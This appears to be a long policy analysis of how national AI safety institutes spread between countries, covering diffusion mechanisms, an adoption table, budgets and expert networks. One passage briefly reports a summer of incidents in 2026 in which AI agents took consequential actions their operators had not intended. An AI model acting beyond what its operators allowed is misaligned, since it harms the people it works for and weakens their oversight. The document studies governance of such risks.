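# How national AI safety bodies spread between countries, and what international organisations contribute

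## What a national AI safety body is and how policies spread between countries

A national AI safety body is a state-backed organisation with technical staff that evaluates advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, researches their risks and advises government. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023 and called them AI safety institutes, or AISIs. Other governments followed within months. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Araujo, Fort and Guest counted seven jurisdictions with similar bodies by October 2024. They thought these bodies were perhaps the first institutional model of AI governance that several governments had adopted in a similar form. Most of the world's governments still have no such body. Part of the reason must be each country's own money, companies and politics. Another part may be how governments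 influence one another's policies, which political scientists call policy diffusion.

It is safer to identify national AI safety bodies by what they do than by their names, which can change. In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, a name he thought better described its work on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The American institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

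### What the bodies do, and what they cannot do

National AI safety bodies mostly test AI models. Staff give a model tasks related to a particular danger, such as finding a flaw in software or answering expert questions in biology, and measure how well it does. They also try to break its developer's safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave two reasons for government to do this testing. The first was that companies did most of the testing of the strongest models themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. The second was that tests related to national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

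Araujo and colleagues grouped the rest of the work under research, standards and cooperation, and evaluation is part of all three. Research covers better tests and more basic questions, such as how to write a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Standards work turns tests into procedures that other people can repeat. Cooperation means sharing methods and findings with companies, academics and other governments; the British institute, for example, published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The mix varies a good deal between countries. Japan announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own, and Britain left standard-setting to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute. The American body sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose main business is standards.

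Most of these bodies cannot compel a company to do anything. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that its institute was not a regulator, would exchange information voluntarily and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. A developer can refuse to hand over a model, and can release one that the testers found alarming. Pre-deployment access, meaning permission for an outside body to test a model before its release, therefore depends on the developer's agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so later, as ExecutiveGov reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The current American remit is also based on voluntary agreements and standards, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

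Being part of government probably still helps a testing body gain access. Araujo and colleagues suggested that a company that turns testers away risks tougher rules later. But they also noted press reports that developers had failed to cooperate with the British institute, which the institute denied. The depth of access also matters, because sending questions to a finished model through its ordinary interface allows a much shallower test than examining its internal workings, as Variengien and Martinet (2024) pointed out in *AI Safety Institutes*. Foreign governments can also block access. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the British institute had resumed testing frontier models after the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States.

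British governments have so far declined several chances to give the AI Security Institute legal powers. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and a second question in October was about binding regulatory functions. Ministers replied in Clark (2025), *AI Security Institute*, and Lloyd (2025), a written answer also titled *AI Security Institute*, that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. When the government announced new protections a year later, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that they included no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

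An AI safety body differs from a regulator, which can demand documents, fine a company or order a product off the market. It also differs from a ministry for AI, which makes policy and is politically accountable for it. In September 2026 Britain's AI minister, Narayan, in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks which frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The institute had measured this increase, but ministers were responsible for deciding how to respond. A safety body is also different from a national AI strategy, which is a document that a country can publish without employing anyone able to test a model.

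### The first-wave criteria and two hard cases

Araujo and colleagues treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and looked for what they shared. All three were technical institutions inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers and no general responsibility for AI policy. The researchers added that the institutes were small and free of heavy procedure, which they thought helped the institutes keep up with the technology.

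These criteria fit the three institutes because the researchers drew them from those institutes, all of which, by their own account, took shape under strong British influence. Bodies outside the group are a better test of the criteria.

The European Union's AI Office meets three of the criteria: it belongs to a public authority, has a unit for AI safety, and evaluates general-purpose models. It clearly fails the other two, because its mandate covers the whole European AI market under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and because it can request information from model providers and apply sanctions, as Variengien and Martinet noted. Yet it also holds technical talks with the American institute and represents the EU in the international network of such bodies. The Office is best seen as a regulator with an AI safety body inside it. The EU began designing an institution for AI in 2021, well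 before Britain had one to copy, so British influence could at most explain the safety unit and the Office's place among the institutes.

Singapore is hard to classify for another reason. In 2024 its government designated the existing Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute. Araujo and colleagues described the centre as a government body that Singapore had repurposed, while Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, placed it in Nanyang Technological University. Both may be right, since a state can fund and direct a centre on a university campus, but how far such a centre is "inside government" is then a matter of degree. The centre has no regulatory powers. It was unclear whether safety had become its main concern, and Araujo and colleagues found too little public information to decide whether it had really become a first-wave body.

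The wider definition, a state-backed organisation with technical staff and the right tasks, covers both cases. It excludes the Chinese AI Safety Network of 2024, in which Araujo and colleagues saw relatively little government involvement. Adoption means that a government has created such a body or formally designated one. Singapore's designation therefore counts as adoption, and Canada's adoption dates from November 2024, when the institute it had announced in April was created.

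### How one government's choice affects another's

Policy diffusion is a process in which one government's choice changes the probability that another makes the same choice. If country A sets up an AI safety body, diffusion means that country B becomes more or less likely to do so than it would have been if A had not, with everything else about B unchanged. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what B would have done otherwise. For example, Japan set up its institute three months after Britain, but it might have done so even if Britain had not.

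One country's institute can also make other countries less likely to set up their own. Britain promised to make its institute's work available to the world, and a finance ministry elsewhere might reasonably ask why it should pay for tests Britain has already run. Araujo and colleagues also worried that each additional institute doing general evaluations would add less than the one before.

Political scientists usually name four mechanisms by which policies spread between countries: learning, competition, emulation and coercion. A hypothetical case shows how they differ. A technology minister is considering a proposal for an AI safety institute with thirty staff, and a neighbouring country opened one two years ago.

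In the case of learning, she sends officials to look at the neighbour's results. They find that its testers caught a serious flaw in a model that hospitals were about to use, and that the institute cost little, so they recommend one at home. If they had found thirty idle engineers, they would have advised against it. Learning depends on results, and the early followers had few to examine. As late as October 2024, Araujo and colleagues could name only the British institute as having published significant work on concrete evaluations. Governments could still have learned something more modest, for instance that a state can hire such people at all.

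Competition spreads a policy when a government adopts it for fear of losing business to a country that already has it. For example, a software company might warn a minister that it will move to a neighbouring country, where a report from the state's testers would help it win foreign customers. The minister might then approve a testing institute to keep the company, even if she doesn't believe that the testing makes anyone safer.

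In emulation, a government copies a policy because countries it respects have adopted it, even without evidence that the policy works or pressure from rivals. For example, a minister might attend a summit where every colleague she respects has an institute to talk about, and decide that a serious country should have one. Learning that a neighbour's institute was useless would hardly change her mind.

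Under coercion, a government sets up an AI safety institute it does not want, for example because a development bank has made it a condition of a loan for a data centre. In this literature, coercion usually means conditions and threats of this sort. Araujo and colleagues observed that only high-income jurisdictions had set up these bodies by late 2024. Loan conditions have little influence on such countries, though pressure from a powerful ally is harder to rule out.

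Real arguments rarely fit just one of these mechanisms. In 2024, Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued that an Indian institute could help counteract burdensome regulation and make it easier to work across international markets, which is close to competition. They also wrote that it would keep India in the international conversation on AI safety, including at the coming summit in France. This is closer to emulation, though taking part in those discussions can also help a country in negotiations.

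### When everyone reacts to the same event

Governments can act alike at the same time without influencing one another. Suppose one event alarms ten governments that would never have thought of an AI safety body before 2022, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of creating one in the next two years. On average, three new bodies will appear in quick succession. On a timeline this would look just like diffusion, although *p*₁ and *p*₀ are equal for every pair of countries.

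OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was such an event. The minister's foreword to the British founding paper called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Mohanty and Bharadwaj also began their history with ChatGPT, which they said spurred policymakers into action. They then called the run of institutes that followed Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park the "Bletchley effect", a phrase that implies influence between governments.

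Governments can respond to the same event and also copy each other. Alarm at ChatGPT may explain why so many governments wanted to act in 2023 and 2024, but it does not explain why several of them chose a small technical institute without regulatory powers, rather than setting up a regulator or a research fund, or leaving the matter to existing agencies. On its first anniversary, the British AI Safety Institute wrote that there had been "no playbook" for what such an institute should be. Governments that acted later had a model they could copy, so similarity in form is better evidence of influence than closeness in time.

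This still does not prove that one government influenced another. Two governments with the same problem and similar civil services may arrive at the same answer independently, and a shared name is easy to adopt. The order of events does not always help either. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same month, although Araujo and colleagues noted that most accounts credit Britain with the idea, since its institute grew out of a taskforce of April 2023. Singapore founded its Digital Trust Centre some months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's release can explain the centre's new title but not its founding. There have also been similar shocks since ChatGPT. Narayan's statement of September 2026 dealt with a summer of incidents in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. Any government that sets up a body in the next year or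 two will have heard about those incidents as well as about its neighbours' institutes.

### Experts, organisations and peers

The four mechanisms explain why a foreign example influences a government, but not who carries that example between countries. Three kinds of carrier are easy to confuse because the same people often belong to all three.

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share causal beliefs, standards of evidence, values and a policy aim, rather than just a subject of study. Scientists would form such a community if they agreed that advanced models may become dangerous, agreed on what evidence would show this, cared about the same harms and wanted states to test the models.

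An international organisation is a body that states create, with its own members, rules and secretariat. Examples include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the United Nations agency UNESCO, and any standing body that governments set up by treaty. The secretariat matters most for spreading policies between countries because it can draft advice and press governments between meetings.

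A peer network consists of direct ties between governments or their agencies, with no standing organisation above them. Examples include summits such as Bletchley, bilateral agreements, and joint tests like the one that the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart ran on the model Kimi K3. Another example is the group of national bodies that governments launched in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members bring their own aims to it. NIST said the United States was taking part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

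Some cases do not fit a single category. Governments at Bletchley agreed to a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the academics who would write it, and the British institute housed the secretariat. The request therefore came through a peer network, but experts wrote the report. It is less clear that those experts formed an epistemic community, because Haas's definition requires a shared policy aim and their brief excluded policy recommendations. Variengien and Martinet published their article on an OECD website with a notice that the opinions were theirs alone, so it is evidence of two experts' views, not of the OECD's advice. The EU is both an organisation that states created and, through its AI Office, an adopter.

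Five explanations compete for the pattern of adoption:

- Epistemic communities: governments acted where scientists worried about advanced AI had persuaded officials that the state must be able to test it.
- International organisations: bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO supplied the principles, advice and pressure that made a national safety body look like the obvious next step.
- Peer networks: governments copied those they already dealt with directly, at summits and from agency to agency.
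- Wealth and domestic industry: rich countries with AI companies and engineers of their own had the means and the motive, and would have acted whatever others did.
- Regime type and alignment: democracies close to Washington and London joined a project that their allies led, while autocracies and rivals stayed out or built something different.

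## Which countries set up AI safety bodies, when and in what form

Between November 2023 and 2026, ten national governments and the European Union either created an AI safety body or gave the role to an existing organisation. All five explanations must be consistent with this short record. The table includes Kenya for contrast because it joined the Network without a body of its own. A dash marks a missing or unclear detail.

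| Jurisdiction and body | Announced | Created, opened or designated | Form | Parent or host | Budget and staff | Founding member of the Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Safety Institute, now AI Security Institute | November 2023 | November 2023 | New body, grown from a taskforce | Cabinet Office since July 2026 | £60m a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120m; over 100 technical staff | Yes |
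| US: AI Safety Institute, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now CAISSI | November 2023 | Early 2024 | New body inside an agency | NIST | About $10m a year; about a dozen staff in 2024 | Yes |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | December 2023 | February 2024 | New body inside an agency | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | Yes |
| EU: AI Office | Early 2024 | May 2024 | Regulator with a safety unit | European Commission | €46.5m to set up the whole Office | Yes |
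| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | May 2024 | May 2024 (founded 2022) | Repurposed research centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50m in 2022 | Yes |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | November 2024 | New body | Federal industry ministry | C$50m over five years | Yes |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | November 2024 | New body inside a research institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | – | Yes |
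| France: national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA) | January 2025 | January 2025 | Consortium of existing institutes | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | – | Yes |
| India: AI Safety Institute | January 2025 | 2025 | Consortium of existing institutes | Electronics and IT ministry | – | No |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | February 2025 | Consortium of existing institutes | – | – | No |
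| Australia: AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | 2026 | New body | Federal industry ministry | – | Yes |
| Kenya: none | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

### The order of adoption

Britain set up the first of these bodies, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023. It was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and became the AI Safety Institute in November. The United States announced its institute that same month but did not appoint the first head until February 2024. Japan, which had led the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI governance in 2023, also opened its institute that February.

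In May 2024, Singapore named its Digital Trust Centre as the country's AI safety institute, and the EU's AI Office began work. Canada had already promised an institute, and South Korea promised one that month. Both institutes opened in November, when the Network first met. France and India followed at the end of January 2025, and China in February. The pace then dropped sharply. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and opened it in 2026.

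Ten of the eleven adoptions therefore fell within sixteen months, in four short bursts, each close to an international meeting on AI safety. Governments like to have something to announce at a summit, so a meeting can lead several of them to time their decisions for the same week even if it caused none of those decisions. This makes the exact month of an adoption weak evidence about its cause.

The order also depends on which event counts as the start. *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (Centre for Future Generations, 2024) lists six bodies by the date on which each got its executive leader, which puts Singapore first, in June 2022, and Britain second, in spring 2023. But Singapore gave its Digital Trust Centre the safety role only in May 2024. That is the date to use when studying diffusion, because the 2022 date would make it look as if Britain had followed Singapore.

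The EU is harder to date. Araujo and colleagues put the launch of the AI Office in "early 2024", while the Centre for Future Generations gave both 24 May and 29 May. The launch date matters less than when the Office took on the work of a safety institute. According to the Centre, the Office's original task was the AI Act, and the Commission gave it a safety institute's duties when the Network was announced. On this account, the EU set up its regulator on its own initiative and added the safety institute role in response to what others had done.

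French adoption can be dated from either of two bodies. In July 2024 France had an AI Evaluation Center, which brought together Inria, the national research institute for computer science, and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing. Araujo and colleagues counted this centre among their seven bodies, though they thought it might belong to a new trend because French policy put innovation ahead of safety. The table dates French adoption from January 2025, when the government created INESIA, a national institute that includes Inria, LNE, the national cybersecurity agency and a digital-regulation unit. Using the earlier centre instead would place France ahead of Canada and South Korea.

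### New institutes, retitled agencies and consortia

Six of the eleven governments created new bodies, most of them inside an older organisation, which gives them a payroll and a legal identity from the first day. The American body belongs to NIST and the South Korean one to a large state research institute. For Japan, Araujo and colleagues named the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation as the parent, while the Centre for Future Generations named the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Both can be right, because the council sets national science policy and the agency houses the staff.

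Britain's institute has come closest to being a standalone body. Its founders wanted a "startup within government", and it has since moved closer to the centre of power. In July 2026 the government broke up the science department that had housed it and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

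Singapore and the EU gave the job to existing organisations. In France, India and China, the new name covers a group of existing laboratories, universities or agencies that keep their own staff. A body of this kind costs little to set up and can be announced quickly, and it suits a country whose experts already work in several public institutes. The size of its staff is also hard to measure, since a researcher at Inria who spends one day a week on model testing may or may not count as staff of INESIA, the French body.

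The Centre for Future Generations argued that the institutes built from scratch had moved faster. The British taskforce published a progress report 81 days after it was founded, and had by then hired people with a combined fifty years of experience at leading AI companies. The American institute took 74 days to hire Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, as its head of AI safety. After 104 days, the EU's AI Office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist.

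This comparison is limited evidence because the think tank measured how soon three organisations hired senior researchers, and the AI Office was recruiting for a regulator at the same time. Singapore is also a counterexample, since its retitled centre had already "red-teamed" a frontier model, or deliberately attacked it to find weaknesses. The think tank attributed part of Britain's speed to support from Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Still, the European case shows that a government can designate a safety body months before anyone is there to run the safety work, which matters when counting adopters.

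In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues suggested that a second wave of institutes might combine safety with innovation or the benefits of AI, which could appeal to more countries, especially developing ones. They had India in mind, where the people involved cared most about AI in health, education and agriculture. India set up its institute a few months later, as a consortium, but no wider wave among developing countries had followed by 2026.

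### Countries that endorsed the idea and stopped there

Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea all joined the agreement in Seoul in May 2024 that led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Centre for Future Generations left all five out of its comparison because none had published detailed plans. Australia, Canada and South Korea later opened institutes. Germany and Italy were not among the Network's ten founding members in November 2024, although the EU, which represents them, was.

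Italy has backed the idea of an AI safety institute and gone no further, but Germany's later position is less certain. After the Paris summit of February 2025, *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, listed Germany in a second wave of emerging institutes, with India, Canada, Brazil and Israel. Its account of that wave gives no name, opening date or staff for a German body. It also confuses plans with institutions elsewhere and gets the name of one of its main sources wrong, so it is a reason to look further rather than evidence of adoption. The best reading is that Germany has backed the idea and may have planned an institute, but has not clearly created one.

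Brazil is in a similar position. Kore and Dhawan reported that it had used the Paris summit to announce an institute for environmental uses of AI. Such an institute might never test a model for danger, even once it opens. Kore and Dhawan also listed Israel but gave no details.

Membership of the Network is a poor guide to which countries have AI safety bodies. Kenya, the only African founding member, is the only one of the ten founders that still has neither an institute nor an office with that role. Australia also joined without an institute, but has since opened one. India and China have bodies but were not founding members.

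A longer list of non-adopters comes from the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most advanced AI carries serious risks. All ten national adopters signed it. These eighteen signatories did not appear as adopters in the 2024 surveys or in a press list of May 2026:

- Europe: Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine.
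- The Gulf and the rest of the Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.
- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.
- South-East Asia: Indonesia and the Philippines.
- Latin America: Brazil and Chile.

This list is more useful for testing the explanations than a list of all governments, because every country on it had at least sent someone to Bletchley and signed a text about the risks. It includes democracies and autocracies, and several rich countries, among them Switzerland, the Netherlands and two Gulf states that have spent heavily on AI. EU members may have thought the AI Office made a national body unnecessary, but France set one up anyway.

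Lists of AI safety bodies are more reliable about which countries have one than about which don't. A New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 named Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as countries with institutes similar to the British and American ones. It left out South Korea, which had opened its institute eighteen months earlier. It could easily have missed a small or recent body elsewhere too, such as in the Gulf.

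### Six adopters or eleven

Six governments have a dedicated AI safety body with staff who evaluate AI models: Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia. A broader definition also counts any office or group that a government has designated for the role, which adds Singapore, the EU, France, India and China and brings the total to eleven.

| Date | Strict count | Broad count | Added since the previous date |
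|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2024 | 3 | 3 | UK, US, Japan |
| End of May 2024 | 3 | 5 | Singapore, EU |
| End of November 2024 | 5 | 7 | Canada, South Korea |
| End of February 2025 | 5 | 10 | France, India, China |
| Early December 2026 | 6 | 11 | Australia |

In the twelve months after February 2024, the broad count rose from three to ten, while the strict count rose from three to five. Most of the apparent spread that year came from governments that gave a new role or a shared name to organisations they already had.

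These totals differ from earlier ones. Araujo and colleagues counted seven in October 2024, when the broad count here would be five. They included the French evaluation centre and Canada, which had promised an institute but not yet opened it. Both choices were reasonable for a survey of who was active in the field. But if a study of diffusion counted promises as adoptions, it would also have to include Brazil, and the number of adopters would depend on how many governments had announced plans.

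Several of these classifications are debatable. Treating the AI Office's safety unit as a separate body would make the strict count seven. The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, argued that the Office "is not an AI Safety Institute" and that the EU would do better to leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution. China's place in the broad count depends on how much state backing its association has. Since the EU includes France, counting only national governments would give ten.

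The strict count is also less reliable than it looks, because the evidence that a body employs evaluators varies in strength. The evidence for Britain is overwhelming. For the United States, it consists of a staff of about a dozen in 2024 and a series of testing agreements since. The 2024 surveys listed evaluation as a function of the Japanese and Canadian bodies but did not identify who carried it out, and Japan's work was mostly about how to design and run tests. Australia's institute is too new to have much of a record. Requiring published test results from each body might well reduce the count to two or three adopters, too few for any statistical comparison between countries.

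### Money and staff

The Indian Express article put British funding at £360 million (about $480 million) and American funding at about $10 million. The British figure covers several years and the American figure only one, so the 48-fold difference overstates the gap in annual spending.

British official figures allow a fairer comparison. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million, so Britain was spending roughly nine times as much per year as the United States. The gap is still remarkable, since most frontier developers are American.

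The newspaper's figure of £360 million is hard to reproduce. The four years from 2026/27 add up to £240 million, the amount in DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. Including 2025/26 brings the total to £306 million, and adding the £100 million that the government promised its original taskforce brings it to £406 million. The newspaper may have counted only some of the early spending.

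On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. Adding this to the planned £240 million gives exactly £360 million, but the match with the newspaper's figure must be a coincidence, because the article came out five months earlier. The Treasury did not say which years the new money would cover. If it were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year. The £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab is separate.

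Before that announcement, the AI Security Institute's yearly budget was due to fall by £6 million in April 2026, before inflation, and then stay flat until 2030. This small cut was easy to miss because the institute still described its funding as £66 million per financial year in June 2026, and Mint's *AI oversight*, a column of September 2026, used the same figure. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which a poorer country could not match by hiring the same number of people.

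The American figure has weaker support, all of it from secondary sources. The Centre for Future Generations reported $10 million for 2024/25, The Indian Express about $10 million for 2026, and Mint $10 million a year. They agree closely, but the two newspapers published within months of each other and may have used the same source. The figure does fit how the body is funded, through NIST's budget, which Congress decides every year. That makes American funding easier to cut than Britain's, which the government plans years ahead.

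The 2024 surveys are not independent of each other. Araujo and colleagues took the figures in their overview, except Canada's, from a brief by the Centre for Future Generations. Both tables list £100 million for Britain until 2030, which would be about £15 million a year. According to the text of the brief, however, £100 million was only the initial investment, and the government had also promised to maintain the yearly funding of 2024/25 until 2030. The official budgets match the text, so the tables alone understate British spending by a factor of about four.

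The other countries' figures cover different periods and purposes. Canada's C$50 million was for five years, or C$10 million a year, which is less than the American budget of US$10 million. The EU's €46.5 million came out of existing budgets and had to cover setting up the whole AI Office, most of which has nothing to do with testing models. Singapore's S$50 million, about US$37 million, paid for the Digital Trust Centre in 2022, before it had any role in AI safety, and how much was left by 2024 was not public. Japanese and French funding was also unclear at that time. Britain's budget is the largest by a wide margin, but the rest can't be reliably ranked.

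Staff numbers are even scarcer. Britain's institute had more than 30 technical researchers by the middle of 2024 and over 100 technical staff by July 2026, when DSIT (2026) also reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. The newspaper's figure of "roughly 100 employees" is probably too low, because the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The American institute had around a dozen people in October 2024. The two oldest bodies in the Network differed considerably in size from the start, and most of the later ones have published less about themselves than either.

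## The case for epistemic communities

One explanation for why so many AI safety bodies have similar designs is that like-minded experts advised the governments that set them up. If so, a country's wealth and alliances mattered less than who advised its government. This would also explain why China, the most surprising adopter because it is not an ally of Britain or the United States, has such a body. Chinese scientists had signed the same warnings as their Western colleagues, and they later built a counterpart to the Western bodies.

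### Haas's causal chain

In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expertise and international policy, Haas (1992) thought that officials facing technical problems, such as threats to the ozone layer, often did not know their country's interest until somebody explained the problem to them. Whoever explains it then has some power over what the government wants. Many scholars of international relations had instead taken it for granted that a government knows its interests.

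His argument has five steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Officials face a problem whose consequences they cannot estimate, and their usual routines give no answer. Haas thought it often took a crisis to make them notice. The evidence would be officials who admitted at the time that they did not know what to do. A ministry with a finished plan in a drawer would not qualify.
2. They ask experts how the problem works and what each response would probably lead to. A historian would look for dated requests, such as a commission or a briefing that came before the decision.
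3. Experts take posts in government or on advisory bodies and gain some bureaucratic power. Names and dates can show this, but the experts must also have held their beliefs before anyone appointed them.
4. The experts narrow the menu by telling ministers which options cannot work, and ministers choose from the rest. To show this, one has to find a realistic option that the government dropped because of the advice. This is hard, since governments seldom publish the options they drop.
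5. Other governments make similar choices. The experts may have spread their beliefs through conferences, journals and joint research, or officials they convinced may have convinced foreign colleagues. The test is to compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, before and after it became active.

An epistemic community differs from both a profession and a campaign group. Members of a profession often agree about causes without sharing a political aim. Haas wrote that economists are a profession, while Keynesians may be an epistemic community. Campaigners share values but may not share an understanding of causes. Haas also offered a test of behaviour. If new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. For AI, the test would be whether the worried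 scientists withdrew if several generations of powerful models turned out to be easy to control.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had focused too narrowly on scientists and single cases. The reliance on single cases is a particular problem for studying diffusion. One country's history can show experts entering its government and narrowing its options, but showing that experts spread the choice between countries requires comparing several of them.

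### Britain in 2023

British ministers admitted uncertainty. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a government press release of 2 November 2023, they gave the new body the mission of preventing surprise from "rapid and unexpected advances in AI". They added that developers would probably release models the next year with capabilities that perhaps nobody would fully understand. Haas's first step requires this kind of statement, but this one came at the end of the process, after the government had made its choice.

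In May, more than a hundred scientists and other prominent people had signed the best-known public warning, a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading Chinese academics were among the signatories, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The statement may help to explain what Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce became, but not why it existed, because Britain had set it up in April. By November the government had spent four months building a team to evaluate frontier models, so that work began in about July, after the warning.

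The clearest case of an outsider who moved into government is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. He publicly called for a slower race towards superhuman AI in April 2023, before the government made him chair of the taskforce in June, so he already held this view when he took office. When the taskforce became the institute, he stayed on as chair, and so did the external advisory board, whose members came from fields as far apart as national security and computer science. The researchers included people with long experience at AI companies. This complicates the case, because some of the experts who advised the state had until recently worked for the firms it wanted to test.

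Under the plan, this team would first set up tests for the next year's models before their release, including open-source models, which anyone can download. The tests would look for harms ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. It is less clear who first suggested a permanent institute.

The evidence is thinnest on whether experts narrowed the options. A worried government could have required licences for large models, or paid universities to study them. Hogarth's team may have persuaded ministers that nobody could write good rules until somebody could measure the danger. But ministers who wanted to attract AI companies had their own reasons to avoid regulation, and the announcement reflected that ambition. In it, they hoped to make Britain "the home of AI safety" and printed supportive quotations from the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Without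 a record of the internal discussions, it is impossible to say whether the experts ruled out regulation or the politicians had done so already.

It is also uncertain who carried the idea abroad. Singapore's minister for communications, Josephine Teo, presented her government's work with the British institute as a continuation of agreements the two governments had signed earlier that year. Haas's theory allows for this, since officials convinced by experts can convince their foreign colleagues. But an explanation based on peer networks would fit the same events without any role for scientists. The epistemic explanation is stronger only if experts were also active in the second country.

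### How the belief travelled

The scientific report that governments agreed on at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led. According to Singer and colleagues, three leading Chinese scientists helped oversee it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its expert advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. The report's writers included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on safety.

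Haas suggested identifying a community's members by looking for names that recur on delegate lists and in the bylines of background reports. Zeng's name recurs often. He signed the extinction statement, briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI and served on a UN advisory body, and he directs a municipal AI safety institute in Beijing.

The report grew out of a summit, unlike the scientific panel that the United Nations later set up. Its brief excluded recommendations, so it is better suited to spreading causal beliefs and standards of evidence than to spreading policy. An official who reads it learns which capabilities worry scientists and how they measure them, but not whether her country needs a testing institute. Its timing also limits what it can explain. The full version came out on 29 January 2025, when seven of the eleven bodies already existed, and the interim version of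 May 2024 came after the British, American and Japanese institutes had been set up. The report could still have influenced later adopters, or helped officials in existing institutes to understand one another.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, come closer to what Haas had in mind, because the participants also say what they want governments to do. One of the main conveners is Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. The participants have published several joint statements about existential risks from AI systems that escape control or are misused. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Chinese and Western scientists signed a letter in Oxford that called coordinated global action on safety research and governance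 critical. Yao and his Tsinghua colleague Xue Lan later co-wrote an article with Bengio in *Science* about extreme risks from AI.

Haas thought that when people in different countries share a policy agenda but no material interest, their cooperation strongly suggests a transnational epistemic community. It is hard to see what a professor in Beijing and one in Montreal would gain financially from the dialogues' statements. The dialogues are therefore better evidence that a community exists than the official report, for which a government chose the chair and paid for the secretariat. Neither shows that any minister acted on what the scientists said.

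### The making of China's association

The most detailed account of experts at work on an AI safety body is about China. Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents to trace the China AI Safety and Development Association to a circle of well-connected people, most of them at Tsinghua. One member of the circle, Yao, told a large conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that humans would certainly be eliminated if they did nothing about AI. Xue, a policy scholar and adviser to China's State Council, had chaired a committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a demand that AI stay under human control. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, had led work on a set of AI principles in 2019.

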